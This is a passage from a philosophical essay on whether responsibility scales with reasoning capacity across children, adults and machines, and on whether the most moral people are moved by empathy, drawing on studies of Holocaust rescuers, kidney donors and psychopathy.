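- Reactivity is the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. It can be weak. There need only be one possible situation in which the same mechanism would lead the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

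Receptivity to reasons has to form a pattern. Suppose Eric sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but doesn't see $1,001 or $2,000 as one. He has recognised one reason without grasping why it is a reason. Reactivity doesn't have to form a pattern, and some critics think Fischer and Ravizza require too little.

Fischer and Ravizza treated responsibility as a threshold and allowed only blameworthiness to come in degrees. If they were right, the scaling claim is false as it stands, though a similar claim about blame might be true. Coates and Swenson think that responsibility itself comes in degrees above the threshold. In their first example, you are stranded at an airport because a friend broke a promise to pick you up. In one version the friend is Marcia, who was depressed and couldn't get off the couch. In the other it is Thomas, who stayed home because one of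 his favourite films was on television. Both knew they ought to come, and both would have left home if it had caught fire, so both pass the threshold, but Thomas seems more to blame.

Coates and Swenson explain the difference by asking how much would have to change before each friend acted on a sufficient reason. Philosophers call a possible world "near" if it differs from ours only slightly, say by an extra blade of grass, and "distant" if it differs a great deal, say by a brief failure of gravity. A duller film might have got Thomas to the airport, but Marcia might have needed a fire or the offer of a million dollars. On Coates and Swenson's account, the nearer the world in which someone acts on a sufficient reason, the more responsible that person is in ours.

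In Coates and Swenson's second example, Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a convenience store. Either would have walked away on noticing a security camera, and the possible world in which that happens is equally near for both, so they turn to receptivity to explain why Davis is more responsible. Coates and Swenson think young teenagers are sensitive to fewer moral reasons than adults and apply them less consistently, because they lack the experience that subtle judgements require. They add that teenagers have trouble controlling their impulses, which is a failure of reactivity. Their account of why adults are more responsible than children therefore already includes impulse control as well as reasoning.

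Other philosophers have tried to explain degrees of responsibility. Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, argues that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive, in acting, to reasons for and against it. Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, connects praise and blame with how hard it is to do the right thing. If patience takes a machine no effort, it would deserve less praise than an exhausted nurse for being patient with a rude man at four in the morning. It would also deserve more blame than she would for being rude to him, because it had no exhaustion to struggle against.

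Tying responsibility to receptivity seems to partly excuse a bigot who is blind to the reasons for treating people equally, and few people want to blame him less for that. Coates and Swenson reply that his blame depends on how he became blind. If he dulled his own moral sense by choosing to dwell on hateful thoughts, he is responsible for the dullness too. If his upbringing dulled it, they accept that he is somewhat less to blame, so a racist in the American South before the Civil War is less blameworthy than one today. Engineers and training data, rather than a machine's own earlier choices, would usually explain what it fails to recognise. Such a blind spot would reduce the machine's responsibility and might increase the engineers'.

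### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A patient has told someone a secret and made her promise to keep it. The case has twenty versions, each with a different fact that gives her a decisive reason to tell his doctor. In one, the secret is an allergy to a drug he is about to receive. A child, an adult and a machine each face all twenty versions, and they tell the doctor only after recognising the reason.

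| Agent | Recognises the reason | Acts on it | Share of recognised reasons acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 80% |
| Adult | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 89% |
| Machine | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 60% |

If responsibility depends on recognising reasons, the machine is more responsible than the adult or the child. If it depends on acting on reasons, the machine falls between the child and the adult. If it depends on how often an agent does what it has recognised it should do, the machine is the least responsible. "Capacity to reason" could refer to any of these, so we must specify which one we mean before we can use the scaling claim to identify the most responsible agent.

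Sound moral reasoning is closest to the first measure. But it seems strange to call the machine the most responsible agent because it knows what to do in eight cases where it doesn't do it. That would be natural if the machine resembled Thomas, who knew he should go to the airport and could easily have gone, but less natural if it resembled Marcia. The table doesn't show which it resembles, because that depends on what would have had to change for it to act. The machine is closer to Thomas if a slightly clearer request would have been enough, and closer to Marcia if engineers would have had to rebuild it.

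The example also shows a weakness in measuring reactivity only by the nearest world in which the agent acts. Suppose one small change would make the machine act, but no other change would. By Coates and Swenson's test it is highly reactive, even though it would fail the patient almost every time. Counting how often an agent acts across many versions of the case avoids this problem, but gives trivial and far-fetched variations equal weight. A good measure would probably have to combine frequency with nearness.

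### What teenagers can and can't do

The gap between recognising and acting also matters in law. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the United States Supreme Court ruled that states may not execute people for crimes committed before they turned 18. Christopher Simmons was 17 when he murdered a woman. He had planned the crime and told friends that they could get away with it because they were minors, so he could evidently reason about what he was doing and what might follow. The court's majority relied on the findings that adolescents tend to be more reckless than adults, give in more easily to pressure from other people, and have characters that are still forming, all of which can be true of someone who understands that murder is wrong.

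Justice Scalia, who dissented, pointed to an apparent inconsistency. The American Psychological Association had told the court that adolescents were too immature for the death penalty, but in an earlier case it had argued that they could make mature decisions about abortion. One answer is that the two situations call on different abilities. A girl deciding about an abortion usually has time to think and can take advice, whereas a boy deciding whether to commit a crime with his friends in the middle of the night may have neither.

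A large 2019 study by the psychologist Grace Icenogle and colleagues supports this answer. They tested people from late childhood to about age thirty, in countries on several continents. They gave participants general cognitive tasks, including memory tests, and measured traits such as impulsiveness and appetite for risk. On average, performance on the cognitive tasks reached adult levels by about the mid-teens, while self-control and the related traits matured later. The researchers compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grew up, so differences between generations could account for some of the pattern. The cognitive tasks also did not measure moral reasoning. A sixteen-year-old could have an adult's memory and still miss moral reasons that an adult would recognise, as Coates and Swenson think teenagers do.

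Even so, the findings count against the simplest version of the scaling claim, that responsibility depends on cognitive capacity alone. If it did, there would be little reason to treat a sixteen-year-old more leniently than an adult. Anyone who supports this leniency must believe that self-control also matters, or that something other than capacity explains it.

### A say in the law

The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe takes the second option in *The Age of Culpability* (2018). He thinks courts should treat children leniently because children have less say over the law than adults do. The most obvious sign is that they can't vote. In Yaffe's view, having a say over the law gives people a stronger reason to obey it. An adult who breaks the law disregards that stronger reason, so his crime reveals a greater fault in how he weighs reasons than the same crime by a child would.

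This view is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on what psychologists discover. Even if the average sixteen-year-old had an adult's judgement and self-control, Yaffe could still defend leniency, provided that sixteen-year-olds couldn't vote. The view also supports leniency for unusually mature children, who would otherwise seem to deserve an adult's punishment. But, surprisingly, it also seems to imply that women who broke the law before they had the vote deserved some leniency. Someone might accept that conclusion but doubt that it covers murder, which is wrong whoever makes the law.

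Applied to machines, Yaffe's argument implies that a machine's responsibility for breaking the law does not depend on how well it reasons. A machine has no vote or other recognised say over the law, so it would deserve leniency even if it reasoned better than every judge in the country. It would become more culpable if it were given a vote.

Yaffe's argument is about criminal culpability, though, and the scaling claim is about moral responsibility. The girl at the morphine pump can't vote, but that isn't why her parents forgive her. Her grandfather's life gave her a reason to leave the pump alone that didn't depend on any law, and she was too young to appreciate it. Yaffe may be right about why courts should be lenient with adolescents without having explained why people blame small children so little.

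### Responsibility without the sting of blame

So far "responsible" has covered several things that may come apart in a machine. In 1996 the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility, and David Shoemaker later distinguished three. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, sets out Shoemaker's version:

- Attributability concerns whether an action expresses the agent's character.
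- Answerability concerns the judgements behind the action, for which others can ask the agent to give reasons.
- Accountability concerns the agent's regard for other people, and it makes the agent a fitting target of responses such as anger.

Daniel Tigard argues that an artificial agent could be responsible in one of these ways without being responsible in the others. Answerability seems the easiest for the machine on the ward. If it raises the dose, someone can ask why, dispute its answer and give it a better argument. The machine doesn't need to suffer for this, and the exchange becomes more worthwhile the better the machine reasons. Attributability is less certain. The machine may have stable dispositions, such as telling patients the truth when they ask for it, but philosophers disagree about whether dispositions without feeling amount to a character.

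Accountability is the hardest to extend to machines. Gogoshin cites the philosopher Coleen Macnamara, who thinks that blame is a kind of message and that the proper response is to feel guilty and express that guilt by making amends. A machine could report its own mistake, apologise to the patient's family and never repeat the error, but it couldn't feel guilty, so the family might find it impossible to forgive. Gogoshin also reports the worry that people who get nothing from blaming a machine may blame a human scapegoat instead.

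Gogoshin nevertheless argues that some machines could be morally responsible in the ordinary sense, because blame and praise mainly work by conditioning. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts, and he may keep his promises in future to avoid being hurt again. But the resentment isn't what made it wrong to break the promise, and his friend usually can't tell whether he has reformed out of respect for promises or out of dread of another scene. Parents also begin by rewarding and punishing small children who can't yet understand moral reasons, and only later try to explain those reasons. Gogoshin concludes that blame and praise set a standard of conduct, which an agent meets if it can reliably follow the moral rules of its society, whether or not anyone had to make it feel bad first.

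The argument makes good sense of childhood, but Gogoshin underestimates how much people care about motives. Gogoshin says that we look into wrongdoers' motives mainly to decide on a punishment, after the first response. Yet when Marcia explains that she has been depressed, her friend resents her less, which is more than choosing a milder punishment. Gogoshin's standard also implies that adults who constantly break moral rules lack the capacity that makes people responsible, though most people would hold at least some of those adults fully responsible.

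Gogoshin's separate answer to the problem of blaming something that can't suffer is to distinguish being blameworthy from being someone it is appropriate to blame. The distinction does hold among humans. A man who cheats on his taxes is in no position to condemn his neighbour for doing the same, though the neighbour is still blameworthy. But somebody else could appropriately blame the neighbour. Perhaps nobody could ever appropriately blame a machine that feels nothing, and it is less clear what calling the machine blameworthy would then add to saying that it did something wrong and could have recognised this.

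Answerability is most plausibly the part of responsibility that grows with reasoning, if any part does. People can reasonably expect more and better explanations from a machine that reasons better. But better reasoning alone does not give the machine a greater capacity to feel guilt, so it does not make the machine more accountable in Macnamara's sense.

### Raising a machine

The philosopher Regina Rini takes the comparison with children further in her 2017 essay *Raising good robots*, which argues that people should treat intelligent machines much as good parents treat adolescents. She argues for this by criticising two other approaches. One is to let machines work out an objective morality for themselves, free of human bias, but then we couldn't tell whether a strange conclusion was an improvement. When the program AlphaGo made a baffling move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its eventual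 win showed that the move was good, but morality has no agreed score. The other approach is to train machines to share human values. Rini objects that machines have a different nature from ours, and that a machine capable of reflection might eventually see its morality as imposed by its makers for their own convenience.

She proposes instead that we start machines off with human norms, then argue with them as they develop their own views. If a machine makes a choice that seems wrong to us but can give reasons we can understand, we should try to persuade it rather than reprogram it. We should intervene only to prevent obvious and immediate harm.

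Rini's proposal suits an agent that is answerable, because it gives the machine more freedom as it gets better at explaining itself. But a machine's ability to explain can improve faster than its ability to act well. The machine in the invented example could give the right reason in all twenty cases and still fail the patient in eight. Similarly, a sixteen-year-old can recite every rule of safe driving and still drive badly, so most parents watch how their children drive before lending them the car.

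Machines also differ from children in who else is responsible for what they do. Parents influence their children but can't design their minds or directly alter them. A manufacturer can do both with a machine, so it has less excuse than a parent for what its product does. The manufacturer's responsibility doesn't have to shrink as the machine's grows, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to be divided. Two nurses who agree to neglect a patient can each be fully to blame, and so could a machine and the company that knowingly sold it with a fault.

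Much of Rini's worry about reprogramming rests on the possibility that machines will suffer. In *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps* (2023), she assumes that artificial entities will one day be sentient agents and persons. Such machines would be much more like children than the machine on the ward is, and it might make sense to hold them accountable as well as answerable.

### Whom people blame

Philosophers' arguments about who deserves blame often appeal to what people would ordinarily say, and psychologists have tested this directly. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the minds of characters including a baby, a young child, an adult, a dog, a robot and God. The answers varied along two main dimensions, experience (including the capacity to feel pain, hunger and fear) and agency (including planning, memory and self-control). People thought that characters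 with more agency deserved more punishment for doing wrong, and they were more reluctant to harm characters with more experience. They rated the baby high on experience and low on agency, and thought the robot had some agency but almost no experience.

People held characters more responsible the more capable they thought them, which fits a version of the scaling claim. But "agency" in the study combined thinking with self-control, so the result doesn't show that people would assign more blame for better reasoning alone. Participants also gave impressions of whole characters rather than judging a particular robot's actions.

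In a 2015 study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, participants read about a runaway train that would kill several miners unless someone diverted it towards a single worker. In some versions a human had to decide, and in others a robot did. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one person to save several, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. So people may hold machines to a different norm, as well as assigning them more or less blame under the same one. This makes it hard to place children, adults and machines on a single scale of responsibility.

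More recently, *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reported two experiments in which either a human driver or an automated driving system faced a fatal choice. The first, with 254 participants, set one pedestrian's life against the lives of two others. The second, with 269, set a pedestrian's life against the driver's. Some participants saw a utilitarian decision, which aims at the best overall outcome, and others saw a deontological one, which puts duties and rights first. Participants rated how permissible it was for the driver or system to make that decision, both before and after learning the outcome. They also rated their moral emotions and how much moral agency the decision-maker seemed to have.

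In both experiments, people preferred to leave the decision to a human and generally preferred utilitarian decisions. In the second experiment, ratings were more likely to fall after the outcome if the decision-maker was human, and less likely to fall if the decision-maker seemed to have more moral agency. People may therefore prefer a human to decide and still lower their rating of that human more readily when someone dies, although ratings that start higher also have more room to fall. The participants in the first experiment were mostly young, with an average age of about 25. Neither experiment measured blame directly. Someone can think that a driver was entitled to decide and still blame him for the death, so the finding about moral agency doesn't contradict the one from 2007.

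Dong and colleagues also discuss earlier research on why people distrust machines with moral decisions, even when the machines decide correctly. Much of this distrust seems to come from the belief that machines can't fully think or feel. For example, people doubted that an automated car had the empathy to feel what a potential victim would feel.

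## Whether the best people are moved by empathy, 1958 to today

To find out whether a machine could equal the most moral humans, we first have to say who they are. The British philosopher J. O. Urmson offered a starting point in his 1958 article "Saints and Heroes". Philosophers had usually divided actions into duties, wrongs and morally neutral actions that are merely permissible. Urmson described a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades, and a doctor who volunteers to work in a plague-stricken city. Nobody could have reproached them for holding back, so they did more than their duty. But it would be odd to call the soldier's sacrifice morally neutral. Urmson concluded that there is a fourth class of actions, which are good but go beyond duty.

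Philosophers call these actions supererogatory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word goes back to the Latin version of the parable of the Good Samaritan, who promises to repay the innkeeper for anything extra he spends on the wounded man. *Saints and Heroes* (1982), a reply to Urmson with the same title, disputes his fourth class. But even if every good action is a duty, some people do far more good than others and sacrifice far more to do it, and a machine should be compared with them. Urmson didn't require such people to act from love. His saints might need extraordinary self-control to do what they did, or might find it easy.

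### Loving Saints and Rational Saints

In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) drew a similar contrast between two kinds of moral saint, by which she meant someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. The Loving Saint finds his happiness in other people's happiness, so he devotes himself to them gladly. The Rational Saint wants much the same things as everyone else, but gives them up because morality matters more, and he feels the loss. Suppose two nurses, one of each kind, cancel fishing trips because their ward is short-staffed. The Loving Saint hardly thinks about the trip again, while the Rational Saint thinks about it all night but works just as hard, rather like Kant's unsympathetic philanthropist.

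Wolf thought the two saints would seem much alike in public. Both would be patient and hospitable, slow to judge people, and careful not to favour anyone for qualities they couldn't help having. So the choice of saint matters little if equaling the most moral humans means deciding as well or acting as reliably, but it does matter if it means being as admirable. Wolf doesn't say which saint is morally better.

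She wouldn't want to be either the Loving Saint or the Rational Saint. A saint who spends every spare hour feeding the hungry has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand, and he may feel unable to laugh at a Marx Brothers film because he has to look for the best in people. She objects more deeply to how the saints give things up. The Loving Saint can drop his fishing trip or his hot fudge sundae so easily that she suspects he never knew what it was to love such things. If the Rational Saint does love them but always denies himself, she suspects he is terrified of damnation or hates himself.

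Wolf concludes that the best moral ideals need not be the best ideals to live by. She thinks that Jane Austen is as good a role model as Mother Teresa, but that it would be absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was a morally better person. The equivalence claim is about moral goodness, so Wolf's doubts do not refute it.

Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replied that real saints aren't like Wolf's. Saints have often offended people by being very truthful rather than very nice, and an exceptional capacity for joy is more typical of them than blandness. *Hip to Be Square*, a later defence of moral saints, also objects that Wolf's definition misses how complex they are. Philosophers can't settle what such people are like by imagining them, but psychologists have interviewed and tested some of the nearest real examples.

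### People who hid Jews from the Nazis

*The Altruistic Personality* (Oliner and Oliner, 1988) is a study of people who rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe. Samuel Oliner, a sociologist, had survived through such help himself. When he was twelve, the Germans emptied the ghetto where his family lived, and a Polish peasant woman called Balwina helped him pass as a Catholic. In *Can Love Save the World?* (2001), Oliner recalled that he and his associates eventually interviewed 1,500 people who had helped others, including rescuers, hospice volunteers and philanthropists.

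According to *The Psychology of Altruism*, a review of the book in First Things, the rescuer study's team interviewed 406 rescuers, 126 people who didn't count as rescuers, and 150 survivors, using a questionnaire with more than 450 items. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, had already examined the evidence for 95% of the rescuers and honoured them. Asked why they had helped, 87% of the rescuers gave reasons of fairness or care. Of the survivors, 83% gave the same account of their rescuers' motives, which makes it less likely that the rescuers were flattering themselves.

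Fairness and care together cover the motives of both of Wolf's saints. The Oliners therefore also classified what had prompted each rescuer's first act of help. They attributed about 37% of these first acts to empathy, 52% to the norms of a group and 11% to principle. Zuzanna Smolenska and Janusz Reykowski, who worked on the project, explained the three types in a chapter of *Embracing the Other* (1992), a book that the Oliners edited with colleagues:

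- Empathic rescuers responded to the particular people in front of them. One explained, "Those Jews came and cried, so what could we do?"
- Norm-based rescuers felt that their church, family, party or upbringing required them to help. One said that he was a Christian and it was his duty.
- Principled rescuers acted on convictions of their own, such as that all people are equal, whatever anyone around them thought. One said he would have helped a Muslim just as readily as a Jew.

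Judging by these figures, most rescuers were probably neither Loving Saints nor Rational Saints when they started. The largest group did what people they respected expected of them. This motive can lead to heroic conduct, but unlike empathy and principle, it depends on the influence of other people. Smolenska and Reykowski report that rescue was more common among churchgoers whose churches encouraged it, so some of these rescuers might have done nothing in a different congregation.

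Feeling for the victims wasn't enough to make someone a rescuer, either. Many people in the comparison groups had wept over what was happening to the Jews, or felt horror and compassion, and still did nothing. Rescuers felt that the same events required them to act. They worked out what someone needed, such as a hiding place, false papers or the words of a Catholic prayer, and they tended to believe they could cope with the danger. According to Yad Vashem's *The Rescuer Self*, rescuers seldom had time for careful thought, and they asked themselves whether they could live with themselves if they refused.

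The three types also overlap. Someone might take in a family because her pastor asked her to, then keep them after a year of shared meals because she had come to love them. Jazwinski and Hill (1999), in *The Lessons of Holocaust Rescue for Teaching the Psychology of Altruism*, describe Corrie ten Boom, a Dutch watchmaker's daughter who hid Jews behind a false wall in her bedroom. She believed in the sanctity of life and had great compassion for anyone suffering, so she fits two of the types. Smolenska and Reykowski admit that they could hardly distinguish people who care about everyone, friends and strangers alike, from people who hold an abstract principle of caring. This is a problem here because people who care about everyone are the closest to agape, and the Oliners could have put them in either the 37% or the 11%.

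The percentages also rest on what people remembered some forty years later. Midlarsky (2005) tested surviving rescuers and found that they differed from bystanders on several personality traits, including empathy but also a sense of social responsibility and the belief that one can influence events. These tests came even later, and years of hiding people may have changed the rescuers.

### Judging a whole life

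A rescuer isn't necessarily one of the most moral humans. Oskar Schindler, a German industrialist, saved more than 1,200 Jews, but Jazwinski and Hill note that his record of helping people before and after the war was unremarkable. The American psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon therefore looked for people who had been good for decades. For *Some Do Care* (1992), a panel of scholars and religious leaders helped them draw up criteria, which included lasting commitment to moral ideals, willingness to risk one's own interests, and humility. They then interviewed 23 Americans who met the criteria, including civil rights campaigners and people who worked with the poor.

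These exemplars mostly didn't think they had sacrificed anything, because what they wanted for themselves and what they thought right had become much the same. In this respect they were closer to the Loving Saint than to the Rational Saint. They also described little agonising over what to do. They were not unusually sophisticated reasoners, and about half scored at the middle stages of Kohlberg's scale, below the stages of abstract principle.

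Colby and Damon had no comparison group and didn't measure empathy. Someone can work gladly for the poor because she has made their cause her own, without sharing their feelings or feeling especially tender towards them. The interviews are better evidence that exemplars enjoy being good than that empathy made them good.

### Giving a kidney to a stranger

People who donate a kidney to a stranger are easier to study, because the act is recent and there is no doubt that it happened. In 2014 the psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues scanned the brains of 19 such donors and 20 other people while they looked at faces. The donors' right amygdala, a region involved in responding to fear, was larger on average and responded more strongly to frightened faces. *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* contrasts the donors with psychopaths, who are less sensitive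 than most people to frightened faces.

A later brain-imaging study, *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress in costly altruism*, tested something closer to affective empathy. Donors and controls waited for pain and then felt it, and also watched a stranger do the same. Brain activity while dreading the pain and while watching the stranger dread it was more similar in donors than in controls. During the pain itself, donors showed more spontaneous empathy, but the difference disappeared when the researchers prompted everyone to empathise. Donors may therefore differ from other people partly because they empathise unprompted.

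*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023), the largest follow-up from Marsh's laboratory, complicates the picture. It compared 347 altruists with 207 controls. The altruists included 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, others who had given one to someone they knew, liver or bone marrow donors, aid workers, and 27 people with a medal for risking their lives to save others.

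One test measured social discounting, which is how quickly a person's generosity falls as the recipient becomes more distant. Participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them and chose how much money to give up for the people at various positions. The results roughly follow the formula

v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

where N is the recipient's position on the list, V₀ is what the participant would give up if distance made no difference, v is what the participant gives up for that recipient, and k is how steeply generosity falls. For example, suppose that V₀ is $100 for two people, but k is 0.05 for one and 0.01 for the other. They would give up $95 and $99 for the person closest to them, which is nearly the same. For the hundredth person, who is practically a stranger, they would give up about $17 and $50.

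Four of the six groups of altruists had clearly lower discounting than the controls, including both groups of kidney donors. Five of the six scored higher on honesty-humility, a trait that involves not exploiting others for personal gain. Four scored lower on personal distress in emergencies. But the altruists did not differ notably from the controls in how much empathy they reported. Although they were less selfish, they were no more agreeable or conscientious.

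Self-reports may understate these people's empathy, because donors typically insist that they are ordinary, and a humble person may not claim to be unusually compassionate. Brain studies don't rely on self-reports, but activity in the amygdala shows only that a frightened face has affected someone, not that she cares about the frightened person. Together, the results fit people who notice distress quickly and care about it without being overwhelmed. Hospitals screen donors and may turn away the anxious, which could explain some of the donors' calm, but not why the aid workers and heroic rescuers also had low personal distress.

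The donors' moral opinions are unusual too. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared 61 kidney donors with 58 controls. The donors were more concerned about harm and more inclined to think that people should help others impartially, but no more willing to harm some people for the benefit of others. These views are close to agape as a principle. Since the donors had already given a kidney, it isn't clear whether they held the principle before donating or came to it by thinking about what they had done.

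### Whether concern makes people help

The studies of exemplars compare only people who have already acted, so they can't show that concern caused the conduct, but experiments on ordinary people can. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues had participants watch a young woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks, and offered them the chance to take her place. Some participants believed Elaine was very like them, which was meant to make them feel for her. Some could leave after watching two shocks, while others had to watch them all.

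If people help only to end their own discomfort, they should leave when leaving is easy. Among participants who could easily leave, only 18% took Elaine's place when she seemed unlike them, roughly as this predicts, but 91% did when she seemed similar. Each group had only eleven people, but Batson spent decades testing other selfish explanations, and the idea that concern for others can motivate help has, on the whole, held up well.

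Batson also showed that concern can make people unfair. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1995, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for an expensive treatment that would make her more comfortable. The researchers told some participants to listen objectively and others to imagine how she felt. Participants could then move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of the objective listeners did so, compared with nearly three quarters of those who imagined her feelings.

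Batson's questionnaires asked participants how sympathetic, compassionate and tender they felt, so they measured empathic concern, not shared pain. The experiment is therefore evidence against the view that only shared feelings make people unfair. It counts less against agape, because participants heard one child's voice and story but knew only that the others were on the list. Someone equally concerned for all the children would have had a reason to leave Sheri where she was.

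### Prinz and Bloom against empathy

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in 2011 that moral judgement doesn't need empathy. Many wrongs, such as evading a small amount of tax, have no obvious victim to empathise with, but people still condemn them. You also don't need empathy to see that a thief has wronged you, since you are the victim. If a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy man for his organs, empathy with the five might even favour killing him. Prinz added that empathy is a weak motive compared with anger or guilt, and that people feel it more for those who are attractive or resemble them.

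Prinz still thought that moral judgement takes more than reason, because it consists of emotions other than empathy, such as anger at a cheat and guilt about one's own cheating. If he is right, the machine on the hospice ward would not need empathy, but it could still lack the emotions it needs to make a moral judgement.

The psychologist Paul Bloom's *Against Empathy* (2016) is mainly about policy and character. Bloom criticizes affective empathy, which he compares to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. For example, after the 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, people sent the town so many toys that officials had to find somewhere to store them, although Newtown is prosperous and children elsewhere needed help more. He wants people to rely instead on "rational compassion," which combines concern for others with careful reasoning about how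 to help them.

Bloom thinks that people need some motive to do good and that compassion can supply it, so he rejects the sharing of feelings but keeps felt concern. He is therefore not defending the Rational Saint, and his position supports the equivalence claim if "agape-like empathy" means felt concern for everyone. But Batson's experiment is a problem for him too, since compassion for one child was enough to distort the waiting list. His account has to rely heavily on reasoning to decide whom to help.

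### Replies from Slote and others

Michael Slote, a philosopher who has defended empathy since before Bloom's attack, thinks its partiality is often correct. Suppose miners are trapped underground, and the money needed to rescue them would save more lives if the company spent it on safety equipment. Most people think the company should rescue the miners. Slote explains this by saying that a person with fully developed empathy responds more strongly to present danger, and he thinks differences in empathy generally correspond to differences in what we owe people. He also bases moral approval on empathy, and describes approval as a warm feeling we have when we see that someone else has acted out of concern.

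Slote's view explains why it seems worse to walk past a drowning child than to ignore an appeal for a distant one. It fits Sheri's case badly, because the other children on the list were ill at the same time as she was, and participants just hadn't heard their voices. It also gives agape little support. If the best people have fully developed empathy, and that empathy rightly favours those who are near, then loving strangers as much as one's own patients would be a mistake.

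Another reply is that empathy is more flexible than its critics assume. People often feel less for a large group of victims than for a single one. But in 2011 Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne found that only participants who expected to be asked for a donation felt less for eight children than for one. Part of what looks like a limit on empathy may therefore be people protecting themselves from a feeling that could cost them money, and they can learn not to do that.

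### Training compassion

In a study published in 2014, Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and their colleagues tested whether people can learn to feel concern without the distress. A group of women first practised sharing the feelings of people who were suffering, then practised compassion by warmly wishing others well. A control group practised memory techniques. At each stage the women watched videos of people in distress while the researchers scanned their brains.

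After the training in shared feeling, the women felt worse when they watched the videos, and brain regions associated with pain were more active. After the compassion training, their negative feelings returned to about their starting level, their positive feelings increased, and the additional activity was in different regions, associated with reward and affiliation. Everyone in the group did the two trainings in the same order, so practice might account for some of the second change, but the control group didn't show that change.

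This result helps explain the kidney donors, who respond strongly to other people's fear but feel little personal distress. It also answers Kant's worry about letting a friend's pain infect us, since people can apparently learn to care without sharing the pain.

It is less certain that the training also makes people behave better. In 2013 Helen Weng and colleagues gave people two weeks of training in either compassion or a technique for managing their own emotions. The compassion group then spent nearly twice as much of their own money to help the victim of an unfair division in a game, though the sums were around a dollar. A 2018 review of meditation trials by Ute Kreplin and colleagues found that compassion increased only when the meditation teacher was also an author of the study, or when the comparison group had waited instead of doing another activity. Nobody has shown that compassion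 training makes people willing to hide a family or donate a kidney.

### What the principled minority felt

Felt concern is common among exemplars, and experiments show that it can make ordinary people help. The Oliners classed 11% of rescuers as principled, based on what prompted them to help. This classification didn't measure what the rescuers felt, so it doesn't show that some people help without felt concern.

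Johan, a Dutchman who evaded German forced labour at 17, joined a couple who were sheltering some eighty Jews. He said that he believed in law and order and that the Germans had robbed people of their freedom. Smolenska and Reykowski quote almost the same words as an example of a principled motive. But in the fuller account in First Things, Johan also says that it "really lit my fire" when the Germans began taking Jews away, and that he became full of hate when they took little children. He was acting on principle but was also furious, and Prinz would say that his anger was what motivated him.

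Some kidney donors come closer to the Rational Saint. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a study of vegetarian children that also discusses extraordinary altruists, notes that some of these altruists explain their actions by faith and others by explicit utilitarian reasoning. Zell Kravinsky, an American who had already given away most of a fortune, donated a kidney to a stranger in 2003. He reasoned that the operation had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of killing him, so refusing would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times the stranger's. This reasoning could motivate him only because he already thought the stranger's life mattered as much as his own. Hume would call that conviction a calm benevolence, and Kant would call it respect for the moral law.

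Kravinsky's example suggests that not every great moral act comes from a surge of empathy. But it doesn't show that someone who had never felt anything for anyone could have done the same. As far as anyone knows, Kravinsky and the principled rescuers all grew up with ordinary human emotions, and they may have acquired their principles partly through those emotions, as Schopenhauer thought people did. People who have had unusually little empathy since childhood are a better test.

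## Psychopathy and autism as tests of whether morality needs empathy, 1995 to today

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include little empathy or remorse, shallow emotions, lying, manipulation and impulsive lawbreaking. Many psychopathic people can explain why stealing is wrong as well as anyone else, but have apparently felt little for others since childhood. They therefore seem to provide a test that the rescuers and kidney donors couldn't. If they behave badly because they feel little for others, sound reasoning isn't enough for good conduct, at least in humans.

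Suppose a psychopathic nurse on the hospice ward gives his patient half the prescribed morphine and sells the rest. He might not understand why this is wrong, beyond knowing that hospitals forbid it, or he might understand and not care. If a lack of empathy damages moral understanding, the sufficiency claim may be false, because a machine without empathy might never reach sound moral conclusions. If it damages only motivation, a machine could still reason soundly, but we would need to know what would make it act on its conclusions.

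### Blair's experiment

In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopathic people understand morality, using a task that the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators had devised for children. Turiel distinguished moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Children as young as three can tell them apart. As *Psychopaths and blame* explains, they think talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. Carter (2016), in *Could Moral Enhancement Interventions be Medically Indicated?*, reports that children justify conventions by saying "those are the rules", but mention other people's wellbeing to explain why hitting is wrong.

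Blair compared ten psychopathic men with ten other men, all in secure hospitals. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the psychopathic men as patients with the legal classification of Psychopathic Disorder. Blair told the men short stories about schoolchildren who did things like hit another child, smash a piano or talk in class, and then asked:

1. Was it all right to do that?
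2. How bad was it, on a scale from 1 to 10?
3. Why was it bad?
4. Would it have been all right if the teacher had said beforehand that anyone could do it?

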